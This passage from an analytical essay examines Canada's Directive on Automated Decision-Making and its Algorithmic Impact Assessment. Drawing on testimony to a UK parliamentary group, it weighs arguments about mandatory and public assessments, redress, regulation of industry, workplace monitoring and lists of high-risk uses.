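Smith said American legislators had come to a similar view. The 2019 version of the US Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required companies to assess "high-risk" systems. The 2022 version covered systems used in critical decisions, such as housing or health care, whatever the technology. Smith thought this was more specific and probably more effective, because it is hard to tell whether a system is high-risk without knowing what it is used for.

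A department has to predict these effects before launch, which is difficult. Smith pointed out that the harms of algorithms fall unevenly, often emerge only after people rely on the system, and may be visible only in aggregate. One rejected applicant, for example, can't tell that a tool rejects too many people from the same region. The Directive's monitoring duty partly addresses this problem, but only if the department looks at the right groups.

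Kaye also argues that when a tool turns the answers into a score, people can misread the number or trust it too much, especially if the guidance behind it is poor, and complicated legal ideas such as discrimination lose their context. A score is still useful for deciding how much checking a system needs, but it is much weaker evidence that the system is fair.

Deshaies also emphasized the human role. When Reevely asked about the immigration department's tool for spousal applications, he said it supported only one of many decisions in each case and an officer made the final one. More generally, he recommended breaking complex processes into distinct steps. Jeffrey MacDonald, a department spokesperson, added that the department's algorithms never rejected anyone or recommended rejection. He said they identified routine applications for faster processing and sent complicated ones for closer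 review.

This is reassuring about refusals, but less so about the sorting. Applicants whom the tool doesn't pick may wait longer, and an officer may start reading their files with more suspicion. The third review, which Deshaies co-wrote the following year, was more cautious about relying on a person to make the final choice.

### Why assessments should be mandatory, early, public and done by a mixed team

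Deshaies wanted assessments to be mandatory because teams are under pressure to launch quickly and cut costs, and an optional assessment is easy to drop. He also thought a binding rule made more people aware that algorithms can do harm. In 2021 he had told Reevely that Canada was a leader partly because it had adopted mandatory rules while many other countries had only issued principles.

Although the assessment was mandatory, hardly any systems had been through it when Deshaies said this. He explained that systems take time to develop and predicted that evidence of compliance would follow. Ashley Casovan, who had helped create the Directive, acknowledged to Reevely that departments could find the process intimidating.

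Deshaies argued that teams should start the assessment early so that it can influence the system's design. If a team finds out late that nobody can explain the system's results, it may have to choose between rebuilding the system and defending it. He warned the parliamentary group against treating the assessment as a "checklist exercise at the end". A week earlier, his team had published guidelines on what information departments should collect before they begin and which questions they should take to lawyers and privacy experts.

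He wanted departments to publish the results because public scrutiny makes them answer more carefully. He also said that publication fights misinformation and helps build trust. His argument for publication is probably his best supported. According to Kaye, clients of the immigration lawyer Will Tao rely on the immigration department's AIAs as their main public source of information on its automated tools. Tao has criticized the AIA process, so his use of the documents is better evidence than praise from the team that runs it.

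Deshaies listed who should do the work: developers, suppliers, managers, lawyers, privacy and policy staff, experts on algorithmic impacts, the people who will operate the system and, potentially, its clients. In a workplace, he said, this could include the affected employees. His colleague Dawn Hall later told Kaye that a broader mix of staff had improved the immigration department's assessments. This is plausible, but neither of them offered a measurement.

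Smith worried that without a workable public method, companies would choose how to evaluate their own products, and that their audits would be too narrow to uncover unexpected harms. Canada avoids part of this problem because TBS writes the questions, but departments still answer them, often about software they bought. Casovan told a House of Commons committee, in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, that most departments purchase their AI systems. A supplier with a product to sell may be the only one who knows how the model works.

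Smith and Leslie both wanted the people affected to have a real part in assessments. Leslie said that this takes deliberate work, because someone has to identify the groups, consider who has power over whom, and decide whether to inform people, consult them or design the system with them. Deshaies said that the AIA has questions about consultation and recommends whom to consult. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide to peer review (2025) also recommends including affected groups in consultations on the reviews, but only "where possible", so a department in a hurry could easily leave them out.

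### Redress, and whether a directive is enough

Clement-Jones noticed that Deshaies hadn't mentioned redress, meaning what someone can do about a wrong decision. Deshaies replied that he should have, and that the Directive requires departments to offer clients a way to have a decision reviewed. His reply was correct, but it didn't address how well a review works when an applicant doesn't know what the software did.

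*Fair process* (2025), a thesis on the immigration department, argues that automated systems are changing how the department makes decisions, and that this affects judicial review, in which a court checks whether an official decision was lawful. If a tool puts an applicant in the slower queue because of their travel history, and the refusal letter gives only the officer's reasons, the applicant can challenge those reasons but may never learn about the sorting.

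Teresa Scassa's *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision Making* (2021) takes "a critical look" at the Directive from the perspective of administrative law. A court normally asks whether the process was fair and the decision reasonable, and a department could fail that test even after completing every step of the Directive.

Leslie called for Parliament to pass a British Algorithmic Accountability Act, with legal duties to consult the public, carry out an assessment that includes human rights and equality, and give people access to information about it. He argued that gaps in the law encourage organisations to do the minimum, and that bad habits then become hard to change.

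One objection is that statutes become outdated. The Administrative Law Matters blog post *Accountable Automated Decision-making* calls hard law "static" and a poor fit for something that changes so quickly. It treats the Directive as soft law, meaning rules without a statute's force. Canada's experience partly supports this objection. The government introduced an AI bill for industry in June 2022, but it died in January 2025 without becoming law, while TBS amended the Directive in 2023. But directives can also be slow to change, as the first review of this one showed.

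Clement-Jones suggested having both an overarching law and a mandatory assessment tool beneath it. That seems the best answer. The rights to know about an automated decision, get an explanation and challenge it are unlikely to go out of date, so Parliament could put them in a statute. Officials could revise the tool's questionnaire as the technology changes.

### Whether the Canadian model could work for industry

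Deshaies said he was speaking personally about industry and wasn't an expert on regulating it. He thought the Canadian model could be a "very useful basis" for rules on companies, as long as those rules covered only systems that make or assist decisions about people. He thought such rules would cover many of the important uses affecting workers.

He gave two main examples of the model spreading. The CIO Strategy Council, an accredited Canadian standards body, had published a national standard on the ethical use of automated decision systems. Companies could adopt the standard, which used an "ethical impact assessment" similar to the AIA. Uruguay's government had translated the AIA into Spanish and changed some questions to suit its circumstances. He added that other levels of government in Canada had also used the AIA.

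These examples show that the questionnaire is easy to reuse, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would restrain a company. Uruguay used it for government, and a standard is normally voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A federal department also answers to TBS, which can set rules and ask for evidence. A private lender has no equivalent, so a law for industry would need to create or choose a regulator.

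The American bill that Smith described was more specific about this. Companies would have sent summary reports to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and the commission could have hired 50 staff for the work. It would have published anonymised reports on trends and a public repository showing where companies had automated critical decisions. Both the company making the decision and the one building the technology would have been responsible. Smith doubted that the bill would pass.

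Casovan's testimony suggests another reason to connect the two sets of rules. She wanted Canada's proposed law for industry to align with the Directive because departments buy so much of their AI. If suppliers already had to document their systems for private customers, departments would get the same information more easily.

### Employees, and when monitoring becomes a decision

Deshaies described recommendations from the third review to the group, starting with extending the Directive to federal employees. He said people had raised many concerns about departments using algorithms to evaluate job candidates, and that his team considered the change "very important". The government made the change a year later.

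He also wondered whether the AIA would need new questions about work, and suggested taking them from the Good Work Charter, the Institute for the Future of Work's list of principles. The questions might cover whether an algorithm affects access to work, changes how fair working conditions are, reduces autonomy or alters someone's role. He acknowledged that his team hadn't researched this in much depth.

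Deshaies said that choosing a candidate is clearly an administrative decision, but that monitoring an employee at work is less obviously one. If the employer later uses the monitoring data to take action against the employee, the monitoring has contributed to a decision. He said his team still had to work out how far the Directive applied.

The 2023 wording helps a little, because it covers systems that make "a related assessment". Software that scores employees for a performance review would probably be covered. Software that only records when people log in might not be, at least until a manager uses the records against someone, and by then the department may have collected months of data without an AIA.

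Leslie described monitoring systems that track workers' movements, word choices and facial expressions, and said that people change how they behave when they suspect someone is watching. They may talk less openly with each other, which damages trust at work. This can happen even if no manager opens the data. Privacy and employment law would have to deal with it, because a rule about decisions can't, wherever TBS draws the boundary.

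### Minimum controls for high-risk uses

Clement-Jones asked whether Canada was so far ahead that it had little to learn from others. Deshaies said the Directive, at three years old, was "really ancient in a way". He was interested in the European Union's proposed AI law, which, unlike the AIA, listed high-risk uses. He thought there was "probably" value in requiring minimum controls for listed uses, but he also wanted to keep the AIA.

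A list of decisions that always require a human would limit the effect of the AIA's deduction for safeguards. If hiring were on the list, no number of points for safeguards could remove that requirement.

Someone has to keep a list up to date, and a broad category can include trivial tools. For example, a program that schedules interviews doesn't need the same controls as one that ranks candidates. Deshaies's combination of a list and the AIA handles these problems reasonably well if the list sets only a minimum and the AIA can add to it. He didn't say which uses he would list or what the controls should be.

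### Has the AIA led to better services?

Deshaies told the parliamentary group that "we're delivering better services to Canadians and to our other clients" because of the AIA. He also said that the process leads to more accurate decisions that people can understand. He gave no figures to support these claims, and very few departments had published an AIA at the time.

The published assessments mostly describe what departments hope will happen. In the AIA for the Employment Insurance model, the Government of Canada states that the tool "aims to reduce the backlog" of recalculations. The department listed this sensible goal as an expected benefit.

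Even a shorter backlog would be evidence for the software rather than the assessment. To support Deshaies's claim, TBS would need to show that the AIA made a difference, for instance by documenting cases where one of its questions led a team to change its design, then comparing error rates or complaints before and after. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Karanicolas (2019) had already observed in *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine* that the potential efficiency gains from these systems are easy to see, while their broader effects on government are much less clear.

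It is easier to believe his more modest claim that the AIA made officials more aware of how algorithms can affect people. A team that has to answer dozens of questions about reversibility, privacy and vulnerable clients will probably consider some of these issues for the first time, though whether it then builds a better service depends on how it uses the answers.
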